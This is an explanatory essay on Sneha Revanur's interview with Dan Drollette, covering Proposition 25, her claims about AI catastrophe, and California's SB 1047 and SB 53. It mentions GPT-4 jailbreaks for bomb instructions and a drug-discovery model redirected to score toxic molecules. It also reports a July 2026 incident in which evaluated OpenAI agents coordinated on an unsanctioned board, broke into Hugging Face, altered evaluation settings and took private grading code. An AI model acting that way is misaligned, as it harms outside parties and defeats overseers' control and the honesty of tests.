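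California kept both cash bail and its courts' risk-assessment algorithms after voters rejected Proposition 25. Before the vote, 49 of the state's 58 counties were already using the algorithms alongside bail, according to the Public Policy Institute of California. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) explains that the proposition would have made them compulsory. Under a separate 2019 law, agencies that use these tools must test their accuracy at least every three years and publish the results, and the Judicial Council of California reports every year on possible bias in state-funded programmes.

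Drollette wrote that the campaign showed "how much just one person can accomplish at the grass-roots level", but it is a poor example of that. Revanur's volunteers ran phone banks and contacted voters, but a few dozen pupils can hardly account for a margin of 2.1 million votes, and the measure would very probably have failed without them. Neither Drollette's introduction nor Revanur's printed answers mention the bail industry, which had the most to lose and was on the pupils' side, so a reader could easily think that they had beaten a powerful opponent.

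Revanur claimed less credit than Drollette gave her. She mentioned the community organisations that had worked with her group, and when he suggested that she might be an exception, she pointed to the 900 others around her. Her own achievement is easier to see after the vote, when she kept the volunteers together and turned a campaign about one ballot measure into a lasting organisation.

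## Sneha Revanur on catastrophic risk and regulation

Revanur founded Encode Justice to oppose the use of algorithms in courts, but by the time Drollette interviewed her she was also warning of "grave existential harms for humanity". She raised the subject herself. Drollette's introduction mentions "outright AI-enhanced catastrophes" after lost jobs, constant surveillance and deepfakes, but none of his questions in the text that Encode reposted is about catastrophe.

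Drollette had asked how Encode Justice came about. Revanur described ProPublica's investigation and the Proposition 25 campaign, listed the group's newer subjects, and then moved on to bomb-making instructions, chemical weapons and systems "slipping out of our control". The next printed question is whether she had expected the group to be so successful, though the editors may have cut a follow-up question. A library abstract taken from Drollette's journal article also mentions catastrophic harms, so the theme was in the published version too.

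In May 2026 Revanur told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that in 2020 she thought the main danger was AI not being good enough, because people would defer to biased or unreliable systems for the sake of efficiency. Friends who expected much more powerful AI failed to persuade her. Then ChatGPT came out in her first year of college, and using chatbots every day changed her mind. She now worries that society underestimates what AI can do. When she talked to Drollette, she was about a year into this change and held both concerns.

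### Bomb-making instructions from GPT-4

Revanur told Drollette that people had already "jailbroken" GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, to get instructions for making bombs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to give answers its developer meant it to refuse. Her claim was plausible in January 2024, because OpenAI had acknowledged at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 that jailbreaks still worked on it, and researchers published more of them that year.

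But a jailbreak shows only that the refusals failed, not that the instructions were correct or contained anything new to a would-be bomber. Home-made bombs are also much older than chatbots and are far from threatening humanity, so this was a weak example of catastrophic risk.

Developers' own assessments have since given her better evidence. In *Governor Newsom's Chance to Lead on AI Safety*, Revanur and the actor Jason George (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had rated a new system "medium" risk for helping to create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, up from "low" for its previous system. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Jailbreaks matter more as models become more capable of giving this kind of help.

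### The drug-discovery experiment

Revanur also said that an AI for drug discovery had designed "tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons in just hours". This claim is based on a real experiment, which Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) reported in a short commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Two of them worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to propose new medicines.

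The idea came from a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats. Before they arrive, its speakers often think about how others could misuse their research, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a 2022 paper about the conference. The company's software normally proposes molecules, predicts how toxic each would be, and gives the toxic ones lower scores. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, the program produced about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes this as a thought experiment that became "a computational proof".

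The experiment produced a list of molecular structures with scores from a model, so "weapons" is the wrong word for them. Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review of cancer drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, but not that the new structures were toxic. The appearance of VX on the list suggests that the search was in the right region, but doesn't show how many of the unfamiliar structures would be poisonous, stable or even possible to make.

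Critics also questioned whether new designs would matter much. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already had enough of them. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway gives his view some support, since the cult used sarin, a known agent, and chose it without AI.

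*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a July 2026 paper, uses the cult as its example of a small group with moderate resources. It distinguishes such groups from ordinary people, who do not understand chemical synthesis, and from states, which could rebuild withheld data and models themselves. Most would-be attackers would therefore still have the hardest work to do after getting a list of candidates.

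The experiment and von Csefalvay's criticism of it were public well before Revanur spoke. The researchers also warned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in a briefing, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

### Losing control of AI

Revanur said in one answer that AI systems were already slipping out of human control, but in another she said only that people "could lose meaningful human control", with consequences that might be "unrecoverable". She gave no example of systems already slipping out of control, and the editors attached no note to that claim, although they had attached one to each of the two sentences before it.

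In January 2024 only the weak form was defensible, and experts disagreed even about that. Eight days after the interview came out, the Bulletin's *2024 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2024) reported that some respected experts worried about existential risk from further advances in AI. It called the point "highly contested" because other experts thought the risk was speculative and distracted from harms that AI was already causing.

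There is much better evidence for the strong form now. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation on August 26, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, covered it in *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

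METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. That is very different from trying to escape human control permanently, and the loss of control was temporary, since investigators could study the agents' reasoning afterwards. But hundreds of agents cooperated in doing something their developer had not authorised, and they harmed an outside company. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Revanur was early in using the present tense in 2023, but what she described had happened on a limited scale by 2026.

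### Drollette on the press, steering and apathy

Drollette offered opinions of his own in three questions. In one, he recalled that about ten years earlier the popular press had covered computing in a fawning, "rah, rah" way, and he asked whether Revanur's peers now saw the problems as well as the benefits. Without commenting on the press, Revanur said that attitudes were changing but that a lot of unqualified optimism remained. She said older people were less sceptical than her own generation because technology affected them less directly.

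Revanur was right about how young people's opinions were changing. An April 2026 Gallup survey of over 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 found that excitement about AI had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year, while anger had risen from 22% to 31%, according to CNBC's *Why new grads are booing commencement speakers*. Her contrast with older people is doubtful. The Guardian's *Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, an opinion piece, cites a 2024 poll in which 80% of Americans wanted California's governor to sign an AI safety bill, a share too large to include only young people. But groups sympathetic to the bill ran or paid for the polling.

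Drollette then suggested that technology could be a force for good but needed active steering, "especially by those affected". Revanur liked the word "steering" because it implies that people have a duty to steer. She wanted them to set "rules of the road" for AI soon, and warned of losing control as she made this point.

She did not take up his phrase about those affected, but her organisation has since moved towards that idea. She told 80,000 Hours that Encode no longer tries to be the voice of the people, because people's views on AI vary so much. Instead, it brings in groups that already have a stake, such as musicians worried about voice cloning and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and lets them speak for themselves.

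Revanur disagreed with Drollette about apathy among young people, although she granted that he would have been right a couple of years earlier. She thought anxiety about the future was now "translating into concrete political action". But by 2026 she had concluded that it was really hard to get political results from unpaid high school and college volunteers, and Encode had become a professional lobbying group. Drollette was wrong about apathy, since young people had been willing to help, but his doubts about whether they could make much of a difference were better founded than her answer suggested.

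### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

When Drollette asked what was next, he thought Encode Justice was working on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Revanur explained that it was a White House project. The Office of Science and Technology Policy released the Blueprint in 2022, and it sets out five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and let people reach a human instead.

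Revanur had advised the office on how to make the principles reflect young people's priorities. Her group first contacted the office in early 2022, but the project stalled while the office changed leaders. That summer the group lobbied senators and published an article in *The Hill* with Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asking the nominee for director to prioritize the project again. She gave no example of a passage that her advice had changed.

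She complained that nobody could enforce the Blueprint. A company could ignore all five principles without breaking the law, and she wanted "regulations with real teeth". The principles also fit her earlier worries about courts, hiring and surveillance better than her new ones. A right to an explanation would help a defendant with a high risk score but do little to stop a group of agents from breaking into a company.

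Revanur told Drollette that Washington was "finally summoning up the political will" to act. There was some reason to think so, since President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### California's SB 1047

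With Congress making little progress, Encode pushed for binding rules in California. It co-sponsored state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, and co-sponsors in California can help negotiate a bill's details. Revanur testified to the state Senate in April 2024, according to her post in American Kahani's *AI With a Cause*.

The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for the potential to cause catastrophic harm and to take reasonable safeguards. A developer that failed to do so could have been liable if a catastrophe followed. Revanur and George argued that companies had already promised many of these measures voluntarily, at meetings convened by the White House and in Seoul, and were resisting only the part that would hold them to their promises.

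Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and eight California Democrats in Congress. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that its requirement for a shutdown mechanism would hold back open-source and academic research. The Guardian's opinion piece called her points misleading and noted that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her start-up. That funding is a reason to read her article with care, but it does not answer her objection. Developers cannot easily control what happens to a model once anyone can download it. Dean Ball also raised concerns about liability when he debated Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*.

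The legislature passed the bill with about two-thirds of each chamber in favour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models although smaller ones could also be dangerous.

### SB 53 and the OpenAI subpoena

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. They recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers, which became the core of Senate Bill 53. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety protocols and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also applies to the most advanced models, so Newsom probably objected to more than the scope of SB 1047.

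Encode also co-sponsored SB 53, and made major concessions to get it passed. The law has no third-party audits, no shutdown requirement and no restrictions on releasing a model. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours, suggested that it was an easier win at a time when legislators were already more worried about AI. Revanur accepted much of this, and said that many companies had been publishing safety plans anyway. But she credited Encode with preserving a provision for a secure channel through which employees can report dangers from models that a company uses only internally. That provision looks valuable after July 2026, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

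She also argued that the failed bill had built the alliances and working relationships that SB 53 needed. Qureshi (2026) goes further in a heading in the summary, saying that SB 1047 "had to fail" for SB 53 to succeed. That is hard to establish from one case, and Revanur has an obvious interest in seeing the defeat as useful.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin told Fortune (2025) that this did not match his experience. While the bill was under negotiation, a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics. Encode handed over no documents and replied that Musk did not fund it. OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation, but Encode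 saw it as intimidation.

Revanur's public statement was conciliatory, and she acknowledged that OpenAI could reasonably have worried about collusion. She later explained that Encode would meet the company's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. OpenAI later supported an Illinois bill with the third-party audits it had opposed in California, and the Illinois legislature passed it in May 2026. Revanur attributed the change partly to pressure from OpenAI's own employees.

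### The fight over state laws

Encode's work in Washington has mostly been defensive. Many AI companies and the Trump administration want federal law to override, or pre-empt, state rules, arguing that a patchwork of them burdens American developers. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Revanur argues that state laws give safety campaigners something to bargain with, because Congress has to offer something stronger if it wants to replace them.

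A draft bill in June 2026 came closer to that than she might have expected. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Encode had lost an audit requirement in California. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

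Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026. The privacy group EPIC was still contesting the administration's attempts to do without one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on November 29 that EPIC argues no president or agency can erase state AI laws. If EPIC is right, California's law stands until Congress replaces it.
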